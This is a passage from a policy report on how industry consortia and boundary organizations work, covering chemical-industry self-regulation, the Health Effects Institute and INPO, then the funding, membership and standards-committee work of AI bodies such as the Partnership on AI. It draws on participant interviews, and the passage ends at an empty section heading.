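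The two teams used different methods, and neither found that membership reduced pollution. Whether it increased pollution is less certain.

### Why accidents may be different

The same two economists got a much more favorable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. To deal with self-selection, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which made firms more likely to join but should not have affected how many accidents their plants had.

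The size of this effect is uncertain. Matching members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, though even that implied savings of $180 million a year. The main method also gave a larger reduction for accidents involving process safety or breaches of the program's codes, 5.75 per 100 plants, than for all accidents. That is odd if the narrower group is part of the total, and it is another reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

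One explanation for the difference between pollution and accidents is that they harm different people. An explosion can destroy the owner's plant and stop production, while much of the harm from toxic emissions falls on the neighbors. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, suggest that companies may follow safety rules out of self-interest. King and Lenox had expected best practices to spread most easily when they also profited the firms that adopted them. If this explanation is right, a voluntary body can transfer knowledge that its members already have a reason to use, but is much less able to make them pay to protect other people. None of these studies tested it directly.

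### What outside certification changed

Critics had long doubted whether members were keeping to the codes. In 1992 a campaign organization, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded and only 17% of those answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced peer review, in which people from other companies looked at a member's management systems. This was not an audit and didn't check whether the company was breaking the law. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the information.

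The association also had a public advisory panel, but an outside panel has little power over an industry that can abolish it. A former member recalls in *Environmental Ethics* that the association abolished the panel in 2000 and ended its successor in 2006.

In 2002 the association approved a stronger check, mandatory certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to complete its first certification by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. This should have been a good test of the theory that the program had failed for lack of monitoring.

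Third-party certification had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' emissions with those of other plants before and after certification began and found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no such effect on the probability or severity of accidents. These results don't support the idea that auditors made the program effective, though they don't rule out a small benefit.

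The auditors' criteria may explain this. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, notes that a company had to have processes for setting and meeting environmental goals, and to demonstrate progress, but did not have to reach any particular level of emissions. The association had still never expelled a member for non-compliance. In club theory terms, certification made a missing management system more likely to be detected but did not increase the penalty for polluting.

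Auditors also had less to add because government rules covered 75% of the program's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, according to the same draft. The draft also cites research in which plants certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, cut their pollution more than other plants did. Outside certification may therefore help in some programs even though it did not in this one.

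| Study | Sample | Outcome | Method for self-selection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, about 1,500 firms, 1987–1996 | Toxicity-weighted emissions | Fixed effects in some models | Members improved no faster, and possibly more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1,759 firms, 1988–2001 | Toxicity-weighted emissions | Instrumental variables | 15.9% higher at members' plants |
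| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1,867 firms, 1988–2001 | Accidents | Instrumental variables; matching | 2.99 or 0.66 fewer per 100 plants a year |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Emissions after certification | Instrumental variables | No discernible effect |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 566 firms, 1996–2010 | Accidents after certification | Before-and-after comparison with non-members, allowing for self-selection | No significant effect |

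### A research institute with two paymasters

Responsible Care answered only to chemical companies. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, depends on a regulator as well as an industry, and is much closer to Guston's idea of a boundary organization. It grew out of a 1977 law in which Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to ban any new vehicle or part that endangered public health, and required car companies to prove that their products did not. In a case study for Guston and colleagues, Terry Keating explains that the law placed a heavy burden on the companies while giving the EPA little reason to trust the research they would produce. Both sides therefore had reason to want research that neither of them controlled.

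The institute lets its sponsors influence what it studies but gives them no chance to edit the results. The EPA and the industry originally paid about $3 million each. They approve appointments to the board of directors, which then acts independently. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, a former Watergate special prosecutor, and its members included the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs. A research committee asks the sponsors what they need to know, designs projects and invites scientists to apply. It then recommends applicants to the board for approval. A separate committee reviews the finished study and gets outside opinions, and the institute publishes that committee's critique together with the scientists' report.

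Independence alone did not make the institute's research useful. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences judged the research to be high quality but not relevant or timely enough. It recommended that the institute broaden its research agenda, improve relations with its sponsors and insist less on equal funding. The institute responded in part by reanalyzing other researchers' data, which soon led to its best-known work.

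The dispute concerned two studies of air pollution and death. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found mortality 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults found that mortality differed by 17% across cities with different levels of fine particles. In 1997 the EPA relied on both to support new limits on fine particles. Opponents demanded the underlying data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Critics attacked the Harvard work as "secret science," according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*.

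Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute to organize an independent reanalysis of their data and agreed to open the data to a team the institute chose. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how the board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and selected a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. An advisory board of scientists and interested parties suggested questions at the start, and a special review panel checked the results at the end.

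Krewski's team first audited the records and repeated the original calculations. It got 28% for the Six Cities Study, compared with 26% originally, and 18% for the Cancer Society study, compared with 17%. The team then analyzed the data in many other ways. The link between fine particles and deaths generally held, but it weakened when the team allowed for similarities between neighboring cities or added sulfur dioxide to the model. It was stronger among people who had not finished high school. The review panel added that no single study of this kind could establish that pollution caused the deaths.

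Much of this was new, and it reached both the EPA and the industry. It is harder to show that it changed a decision, because the EPA had adopted its limits three years earlier. The reanalysis may have stopped opponents from overturning those limits, but showing this would require knowing what would have happened without it. The stronger evidence is that people who distrusted each other let one body examine confidential data, and that it published findings that helped each side's case. It confirmed the researchers' numbers and found some of their critics' doubts about interpretation reasonable.

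The Health Effects Institute is still operating. Its *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a study it funded, which found that national tailpipe rules had probably reduced harmful birth outcomes, while local measures against traffic congestion had apparently done little. The result is inconvenient for the car industry, which helped pay for the study and might prefer weaker rules. A federal grant listed by HigherGov covers the EPA's contribution to the institute's 2025–2030 plan.

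### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is an industry body like the one behind Responsible Care, but it checks its members much more closely. US nuclear operators founded it in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its inspection teams include staff from other operators' plants, who can recognize good practice and take ideas back to their own plants. INPO then rates the plant. It doesn't publish the ratings, but chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

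This combination gives operators several reasons to listen. An engineer may accept criticism from someone who does the same job elsewhere, and confidentiality makes it safer to admit a problem. A chief executive who isn't swayed by either may still care about the insurance bill or the opinion of other chief executives. A serious accident at one plant could also turn the public and the government against all the operators.

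The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up INPO with its power to shut down reactors. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice given its assessment of a plant to the commission, which then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, whose research King and Lenox draw on, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

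Rees's account is a case history with no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe in their draft that nearly all the firms in a concentrated industry tend to join such a program at about the same time, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Nuclear operators were also learning from Three Mile Island in other ways and facing tighter regulation. The history makes it plausible that INPO improved safety, but it can't show by how much or which part of the system mattered most.

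King and Lenox thought the regulator was important, and proposed that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders." These outsiders must be independent enough to punish a member and informed enough to know when one deserves it. They might be regulators, independent certifiers, journalists or campaign groups. This idea fits the failure of certification in the chemical industry, where the auditors were outsiders but did not measure the harm or penalize it.

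### Research for farmers and ministries in the tropics

INPO and the Health Effects Institute both work with powerful, well-organized groups. In some disputes one side is much weaker, which makes a fair process harder to arrange. *Toward a General Theory of Boundary Work* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2010) examines this problem in a program of CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centers. The program looked for ways to raise the incomes of poor farmers at the edges of tropical forests without causing more deforestation. From 1994 it worked at ten sites in places such as the Amazon, the Congo Basin and Indonesia.

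Clark and colleagues compared different uses of research within the program. They drew on site visits, records, an online self-assessment by 42 of the program's researchers, later fieldwork in Indonesia, and 74 interviews with scientists, farmers, officials and advocates. They found, as Cash and colleagues had argued, that research people were going to act on had to be credible and relevant, and also needed a fair process when several groups were in conflict.

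The work went badly when the program ignored one of these needs. At first its natural scientists tried to handle social questions themselves, and the mediocre results threatened the whole program's credibility. The program improved matters by contracting social scientists to work on shared problems and taking both groups on field trips together. It had also taken its initial definition of the problem largely from international environmental advocates, who blamed small farmers for clearing forest. Its own early research contradicted this, so it began giving national and local decision-makers more say in what to study.

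In some countries, the scientists worked for government ministries and could not safely contradict official policy. The program gave them a group of independent peers with whom they could separate what they knew from what their employer wanted them to teach. A company's safety researchers could need a similar group.

The hardest case was Sumberjaya, a coffee-growing district in Sumatra. Officials believed that coffee farms were damaging the water supply downstream, and police had evicted farmers from land classified as protected forest. The program's researchers met separately with farmers, officials and forestry experts before bringing them together. They found that coffee grown among other trees could both protect the watershed and provide an income. This finding became the basis for permits that let farmers stay if they met certain conditions. An independent analysis four years into the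 work concluded that the permit system had contributed significantly to sustainable development.

Successful work generally involved the people affected, made the researchers answerable to them and produced something everyone could use, such as a map, model or permit. But formal accountability was almost absent in the most political cases, including Sumberjaya, which had no institution that all sides trusted. The program succeeded there because a few respected people were determined to be fair. Success without formal accountability is a difficulty for Guston's accountability condition. Reliance on a few individuals is also a weak basis for a permanent body, and Clark and colleagues left open whether the arrangement could survive once those people left.

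The study shows how such work can succeed, but it is weaker evidence of what success requires because it covers a single program and mostly its successes. Some members of the research team also worked for the center that ran the Indonesian project.

### A bleaker review of multistakeholder bodies

MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that studied multistakeholder initiatives for a decade, reviewed 40 international ones that set standards for how companies should behave in areas such as labor, mining and farming. The Partnership on AI is a body of the same general kind. MSI Integrity concluded in 2020 that the 40 initiatives had failed to hold companies to account or protect people from abuse, though they could be useful for building trust and sharing experience. The people the standards were meant to protect seldom had a seat on the governing body.

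Defenders of these initiatives can reasonably reply that many of them work in places where governments enforce the law poorly, and that a voluntary standard may be better than nothing. The review also lacked a comparison like those economists could make in the chemical industry, so it can't show how the same companies would have behaved without the initiatives. Its criticism is strongest where a company or government treats membership as a substitute for regulation. It matters less for a body that claims only to help its members learn, which would have to be judged by whether its members learn.

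### What carries over to AI

The chemical industry's experience is a warning for any AI consortium that lets members judge their own progress and never expels anyone. Steady improvement across the industry can make such a consortium look effective when it isn't. An audit may not help much if it only confirms that a lab has a process for managing risk, as an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard from the SC 42 committee, does.

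If self-interest explains the difference between accidents and pollution, labs should be quicker to share some kinds of safety knowledge than others. A lab has more reason to act on a warning that thieves are trying to steal its model than on evidence that its product is slowly harming people who aren't its customers, or that a release should wait for tests its competitors are skipping.

Nobody can check this for AI the way King and Lenox did for chemicals. They had ten years of public reports from thousands of plants, measured in pounds of named substances. They warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI has no comparable register. Some of the harms that most concern safety researchers are also rare or have never happened, and King and Lenox left accidents out of their study partly because rare events are a poor measure of a firm's performance.

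The Health Effects Institute had the advantage of established ways to count deaths, measure particles and test a statistical model, even though the two sides disagreed about what the mortality studies meant. Researchers have no equally accepted test for whether an AI model would deceive the people evaluating it. Speed is also a problem, since the reanalysis took from 1998 to 2000, and an AI lab can release several generations of models in that time.

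The way the institute handles confidential data could still work for AI. A jointly funded body could choose independent researchers, give them access to a lab's unreleased model or incident records, and publish their findings with a separate critique. The lab would not have to make the records public. But it would have to agree to give the researchers access, and the car companies joined the institute only after Congress made them responsible for proving that their products were safe.

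INPO's members resemble the frontier labs in that there are few of them and one company's disaster could lead to restrictions on them all. But regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so an operator could help another plant without losing business to it. Frontier labs compete for customers, staff and investment, and a lab that shares a safety method may help a rival release its next model sooner.

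INPO could also report a dangerous plant to an agency with the power to close it. The British and American government AI institutes have no such power. A consortium that reported a reckless member to one of them would rely on the lab to follow the institute's advice, or on another part of government to act.

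## Membership, funding and voting records

Tax returns, membership lists and voting rules show who can influence a boundary organization, so they are the simplest way to check whether it is accountable to more than one side. These records are much more complete for some organizations than for others.

### Who pays for and runs the Partnership on AI

Six technology companies gave the Partnership on AI multi-year grants at the start: Amazon, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Google together with its DeepMind lab, IBM and Microsoft. Each took a seat on the board, with Google and DeepMind sharing one. According to its governance page, the Partnership recruited six directors from civil society, universities and philanthropy to match the six company directors.

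The Partnership on AI counted 98 partners in its annual report for 2020: 52 non-profits, 26 academic institutions, 17 companies and 3 media organizations. Companies made up about one in six partners, but the bylaws give them as many board seats as the non-profit side. The board must also approve every new partner.

At the end of 2024 the board had 19 voting members, and the Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) classifies 17 of them as independent. On a US tax return, "independent" means roughly that a director doesn't draw pay from the organization or do business with it, so an employee of a donor company can still qualify. Nineteen members can't be split equally between two sides, so either one seat was vacant or at least one director, perhaps the chief executive, counted toward neither side. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*,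 a collection of the filings, lists Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as chair in every return from 2017 to 2023. Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation, a philanthropic funder, was vice chair in those years.

The Partnership took in $9.0 million in 2024, of which $8.4 million was contributions and most of the rest was rent. Its return does not show how much of the money came from companies and how much from foundations, because the form has no separate lines for them.

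The return does show how far the Partnership depends on large donors. To test whether a charity has broad support, the US tax authority adds up five years of contributions and sets aside whatever any one donor gave above 2% of the charity's total support. For the Partnership, that threshold was about $700,000 for 2020 to 2024, and the amounts above it came to $15.0 million of the $33.3 million in contributions. That is 45%, and the large donors' full share was higher because the $15.0 million leaves out the first $700,000 from each of them. These donors could be companies, foundations or both.

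To limit what corporate donors can buy, the Partnership treats its main corporate funding as general operating support, which donors can't earmark for a project or give in exchange for a service. This rule prevents a company from paying for a favorable study of its own product, but the company can still give less the next year.

The Partnership's accounts suggest that losing donors would hurt it. It ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million. Contributions rose by more than 40% in 2024, and it ended that year with a surplus. A reserve from early grants let it cover the deficits without closing, but it has used up about half of its savings and so has more reason to worry about whether donors will renew.

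### Six members or two hundred

The Frontier Model Forum has a much simpler structure. It calls itself an "industry-supported non-profit" in *Advancing frontier AI safety and security*, and it had six member companies in mid-2025. If they paid equal fees, losing one would cost the Forum a sixth of its fee income.

The consortium that NIST convenes has a large and varied membership with very little control over it, whereas the Forum has a few similar members who fully control it. The consortium started in February 2024 with more than 200 organizations, but NIST decides the scope of their work, as it did when it redirected the consortium in 2026.

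Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all helped found the Partnership on AI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and have staff on the British committee that helps decide how the UK votes on European AI standards. A lab that dislikes what one body is doing can put its effort into another, while a small charity would have trouble following all of them.

### How a standard gets made

Standards bodies divide up control by a formal procedure, and the people who write a standard are often not the ones who vote on it. The process has four main steps:

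1. Somebody proposes a standard. In SC 42, the international AI committee, the proposal comes from a member and the other members have to approve it. For the EU's AI Act, the European Commission made a formal request to CEN and CENELEC in 2023 and amended it in 2025.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft, usually starting from texts that its own members send in.
3. Other people comment on the draft, and the experts meet to settle the comments. In Europe this step includes a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains. ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation.
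4. The national standards bodies vote on the final text. For an AI Act standard, the Commission then decides whether to endorse it.

Every national delegation in SC 42 has an equal vote, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, and companies have no vote of their own at this stage. Each country settles its position beforehand in a "mirror committee", where companies, universities and charities can take part. The head of the delegation must present the agreed position, even if they or their employer disagrees with it.

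But a multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, and so take part in many mirror committees at once. It can also send engineers to the working groups, where experts speak for themselves and their employers rather than for a country. These groups work by consensus, and the convenor, who chairs the group, judges when they have reached it.

A company can also shape a European AI standard before work on it starts in Europe. Its engineers may help draft an international text in SC 42 that later becomes much of the European version, because CEN and CENELEC adopt many international standards directly. Across all subjects, these made up 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's, according to a December 2023 report by the two bodies. By June 2025 they had published 11 documents on AI, most of which came from the international bodies, according to ETUC's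 *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025).

The procedure is also slow. Committees typically revise an international standard every five years, although they can start sooner. JTC 21, the European AI committee, has fallen behind its timetable, and in 2025 it decided to set strict time limits for settling comments. The limits should speed up the work, but they probably favor organizations with staff who can respond at short notice.

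### Who does the drafting

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the people on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to compile one for *Bias baked in* (2025). Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added people whom others had named in posts, and found a few more through sources such as conference biographies.

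Of the 143 people identified on the committee, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, usually one per company, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei each had four current employees on the committee.

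Some national bodies do publish the membership of their mirror committees, and these lists show a similar pattern.

| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (Europe) | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| AFNOR (France) | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| BSI (UK) | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
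| Dutch AI committee | 52 | 30 people | Not given | Fewer groups than there are branches of Philips |

The data on SC 42 are much poorer. The most recent count of ISO participants that Corporate Europe Observatory could find dates from 2004 and covers standards in general. Companies and consultants made up half of the participants in that study, and non-governmental organizations made up 3%. For SC 42 itself, the group could only point to who held senior positions. A vice president in Huawei's research arm chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia convened some of its working groups.

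The LinkedIn search behind the JTC 21 count missed at least 57 people, since officials replied in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the committee had more than 200 registered experts. With a true total of 200, the share of corporations and consultancies would fall from 55% to 39% if everyone missing came from outside industry, or rise to 68% if they all came from industry. Consultants may be overrepresented in the count, because one looking for clients has more reason to mention the committee on LinkedIn than a civil servant does, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertises their membership online.

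The Commission did not dispute the main finding at the time. It acknowledged that industry was still the majority, calling this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also argued that civil society was clearly better represented than in work on other safety laws, and named groups such as 5Rights, which campaigns for children online, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

A year later, in February 2026, the European Commission gave a different answer in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. It cited the results of a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025, in which civil society organizations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

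The two counts may disagree less than they seem to. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants as industry because consultants often work for companies and needn't say publicly which ones. In the questionnaire, some consultants may have described themselves as independent. If all 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample were counted outside industry, corporations would make up 38% of the sample and everyone else 62%. Participation could also have changed between the two counts, or industry experts may have been less likely to answer the questionnaire. Outsiders can't check its categories or response rate because the results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform.

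An official list wouldn't show how many members came from industry either, because the platform records which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics on this.

### What a seat costs

Anyone who wants to join a national delegation usually has to pay the national body a membership fee first. Experts generally also cover their own travel and hotels, and their employers have to spare them for work that goes on for years. These costs are trivial for a large technology company but can keep out a charity or a start-up. People with ties to industry have complained about this, as well as campaigners. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports an imbalance of participation and influence in the committees. Kilian sits on the board of a German AI trade association and runs an AI testing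 company, and Jäck works for an institute set up by a venture capital firm.

EU law is meant to correct this by guaranteeing a place to four European organizations, one each for small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. The EU also funds their participation, with average annual grants of €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. These grants have to cover standards on every subject, from toys and machinery to AI. A Commission evaluation found that the funding mostly offsets the organizations' costs, but that long procedures and a lack of specialist skills still hinder them.

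The four organizations can speak and comment, but they can't vote. They also have no automatic right to attend the international committees, where much of the text originates. Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees said that attending both sets of committees would take double the resources.

Some of these organizations still hold positions that give them more influence than a single vote would. Small Business Standards convenes the JTC 21 working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the AI Act. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS also has a seat, but seems to follow the work without taking much part in the technical discussions.

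Seven Commission officials were also registered as observers in early 2026, most of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act. They advise on the law and review drafts but do not write them or vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and sent back a list of problems.

### What a headcount leaves out

A seat count shows who has an opportunity to influence a body but not who uses it, so it can overstate or understate a group's influence. Civil society and academic groups made up about four-fifths of the Partnership on AI's partners in 2020, but a handful of large donors could still have had more say. On a standards committee, many listed members do very little. One officer of a national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote anything.

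Committee seats and positions were a poor guide to the outcome of a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard in SC 42 and was also the editor for the matching item in JTC 21. Large American companies pushed hard, according to an expert who sat on both committees, for Europe to use the standard as the quality management standard under the AI Act, but they did not succeed.

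The companies did not get what they wanted. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text of ISO/IEC 42001 line by line and depart from it where European law required. The Commission then judged 42001 unsuitable because it deals with risks to the organization using it, while the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. In this case, the power to reject the finished standard mattered more than the number of engineers on the committee. The companies may still have benefited, because the argument delayed work on the standard by more than a year.

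Company engineers may also be on these committees because nobody else knows enough. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude everyone who works for a provider of AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge the standards need. This is a strong argument for having company engineers on the committee, but a much weaker one for letting a single company send four of them or letting consultants keep their clients secret.

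To find out who influenced a standard, a researcher would need to know who proposed each change and what happened to it. Agendas and minutes would help, but CEN and CENELEC share them only with participants. Their code of conduct also restricts what participants can reveal about one another, although less than Corporate Europe Observatory's quotation from it implied. The full rule concerns people who use meeting information that is not in the official minutes.

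The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the issue after Corporate Europe Observatory complained in July 2025. The Commission argued that draft standards and minutes are not yet part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money by selling standards. In a letter of April 2026, Anjinho noted that the EU's highest court had ordered public access to finished standards but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). Two days later, Anjinho nevertheless asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more open (European Ombudsman,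 *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

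## Interviews and testimony from participants

Participants in these organizations can describe what membership lists and voting rules don't show, such as whether anyone listened to them. The most detailed study of this kind is about the Partnership on AI's work on synthetic media (realistic images, video and audio made or altered with AI), and its author also ran that work.

### A framework without an auditor

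The Partnership launched its guidance on synthetic media in February 2023, after a year of drafting with more than 50 organizations, including start-ups, social media platforms, newsrooms and human rights groups. Its staff had the most control over the wording and deliberately limited policymakers' involvement.

Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* provides guidance for companies that build the tools, people who create media with them, and those who distribute the results. It deals mainly with consent, transparency and disclosure. Disclosure can be direct, such as a label that viewers see, or indirect, such as information about a picture's origin embedded in the file. Under the framework, toolmakers should try to build in indirect disclosure, and platforms should act promptly once they know they are carrying a harmful fake, for instance by labeling or removing it.

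Signatories promised to discuss the guidance with one another and to contribute an annual case study on how they had explored it in practice. The Partnership said it would not audit or certify anyone, and compared the framework to a constitution rather than a set of laws. In club theory terms, a company could improve its reputation by signing, with little risk of being caught falling short, because it wrote the only required report on itself.

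All 18 supporters eventually filed one case each, although they had originally committed to one a year. Ten filed in March 2024, when Partnership on AI added a case of its own, and five more followed in November. The last three came from Google and two civil society groups, Meedan and Code for Africa, according to the Partnership's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*.

The form for the first round was Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media Case Study Template* (2024). Supporters had to say which challenges they had failed to overcome and what made the framework hard to apply, but they could choose which of the principles to discuss. They also had to say whether the framework had improved any of their procedures, but saying whether it had made any of them harder was optional. The form had no question about what they would have done without the framework.

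The cases show how much room the framework left for judgment. The BBC used AI to swap the faces of interviewees who needed anonymity, while the Canadian broadcaster CBC decided against using AI to hide a source's identity. Meta had put a "made with AI" label on some pictures that people had only slightly edited, and it revised its approach after they complained. The complaints seem to explain that change without the Partnership's influence. Several civil society groups wrote about other people's media instead of their own practice. Code for Africa, for example, examined an AI-generated video of a burning South African flag that a political party distributed before the 2024 election. The Partnership acknowledged that the group's recommendations could not have prevented the video.

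Claire Leibowicz, who led this work at the Partnership, made larger claims in the Content Authenticity Initiative's late 2024 interview, *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?* She said that Meta, Google and OpenAI had referred to the framework when developing policies and practices, and that the Partnership had "greatly shaped" the thinking and writing of a NIST working group on synthetic content. If so, the guidance reached people who could act on it, but the companies might have adopted the same policies without it.

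### Twenty-three interviews about synthetic media

*Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) reports hour-long interviews with 23 people. Thirteen came from organizations that had taken part in at least one of two Partnership projects: seven from industry, three from the media and three from civil society. Their jobs ranged from engineering and product work to news and advocacy. The other ten were policymakers, six in North America and four in Europe, who had not taken part. Leibowicz included them partly because they might be more critical of voluntary efforts.

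The two projects were the framework and the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition Facebook ran for software that could spot faked media. The Partnership helped govern the competition.

The changes participants described were mostly in how they saw the technology. An industry participant was surprised by how little watermarks helped to identify synthetic media, and a civil society participant by how unreliable detection software still was. Another learned from the challenge how hard it is to write a useful label. A media participant concluded from the challenge that using deepfake detectors would be "unethical", apparently because people who make fakes can learn to evade them.

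These answers are decent evidence that the projects taught participants something, but much weaker evidence that anyone acted on it. The paper does not trace any of these lessons to a particular product or policy decision, partly because Leibowicz asked participants what insights they had gained, but not what their organizations had done differently as a result. She did ask the policymakers how other sectors had informed their work, and they said that well-timed voluntary guidance was useful to them.

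Participants disagreed about what voluntary guidance can achieve. One person from industry called it an important first step toward agreement, which could later inform legislation. Another, who had worked on voluntary commitments, said they were "not effective at motivating action of any kind", although they revealed what the signatories wanted. A policymaker joked that companies send NIST Valentine's cards, because they get credit for following its guidelines and nobody enforces them. Many interviewees thought voluntary guidance could not replace regulation.

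One civil society participant described the Partnership's position in terms close to Guston's theory. The Partnership was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", this person said, but it had "just enough distance" and understood that it would lose its place if it did too much for industry. By this account, civil society limited how far the Partnership favored industry, even without much formal power over it. This is only one member's impression, but it comes from the side that had the most reason to complain.

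Interviewees from every sector said progress depended on trust and on being open about what companies stood to gain or lose. A media participant thought people stopped defending corporate positions once they had known each other long enough. The same participant said whoever controls a screen is reluctant to give up any space on it, which makes it hard to agree on a standard label. Building trust became harder after ChatGPT's release in 2022, because pressure for quick rules left less time for the early and continuing conversations that a civil society participant considered essential.

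Leibowicz has worked at the Partnership since it began, led both projects, and was still a full-time employee when she did the study. She did it in her own time for a doctorate at Oxford, and the Partnership had no editorial control. She acknowledges that some readers may think she avoided difficult questions, but argues that people were more open with someone who worked in the field. Some answers were blunt, which supports her argument. But participants who wanted to keep working with the Partnership had a reason to be polite to Leibowicz, who headed its media program and knew who they were, even though the paper doesn't name them.

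The choice of interviewees also favors the Partnership. Leibowicz prioritized people who had taken part in both projects, who were probably more committed than most, and she notes that participants were likely to be inclined toward this way of working. Several others declined because of employer constraints. The sample could not include organizations that had given up on the Partnership before these projects.

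### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights organization, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year. When it joined, it had warned in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles were only a first step and needed binding safeguards.

In its resignation letter, Access Now told the leaders of the Partnership on AI (PAI) that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" there. Access Now had hoped to affect how companies behaved, but it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude" of its corporate members, or that it got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wrote that it had learned from conversations with its peers.

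Access Now also gave a different kind of reason in its letter, which was that it wanted governments to ban facial recognition and other technologies that allow mass surveillance, and it recognized that the Partnership would not adopt this position. According to VentureBeat, the American Civil Liberties Union and two other members had led or supported such bans, while Amazon and Microsoft, also members, were among the best-known sellers of the technology. The Partnership needed all of these members, so it could hardly take a side. This part of the complaint provides little evidence about knowledge transfer, since a company can understand the case against its product and still want to sell it.

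Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the Partnership had been running programs for only two years. She told VentureBeat that its corporate members had already made some "incremental choices" because of their involvement. She cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which the Partnership oversaw, but taking part doesn't show that either company changed its own practices. Her more relevant example was work on fairness, accountability and transparency, which she thought had influenced how companies handled these problems internally. She declined to name the companies, so outsiders could not check this.

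VentureBeat also reported that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers. This may have helped companies speak freely, but it left the Partnership without evidence when a member accused it of having no effect. Access Now could not determine whether the accusation was true either, because in a year of attending meetings it saw how companies behaved there but very little of what happened inside them.

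In June 2020, during the nationwide protests over George Floyd's murder, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition to the police. The timing suggests that they were responding to public pressure rather than to anything that happened in the Partnership.

### The groups that stayed

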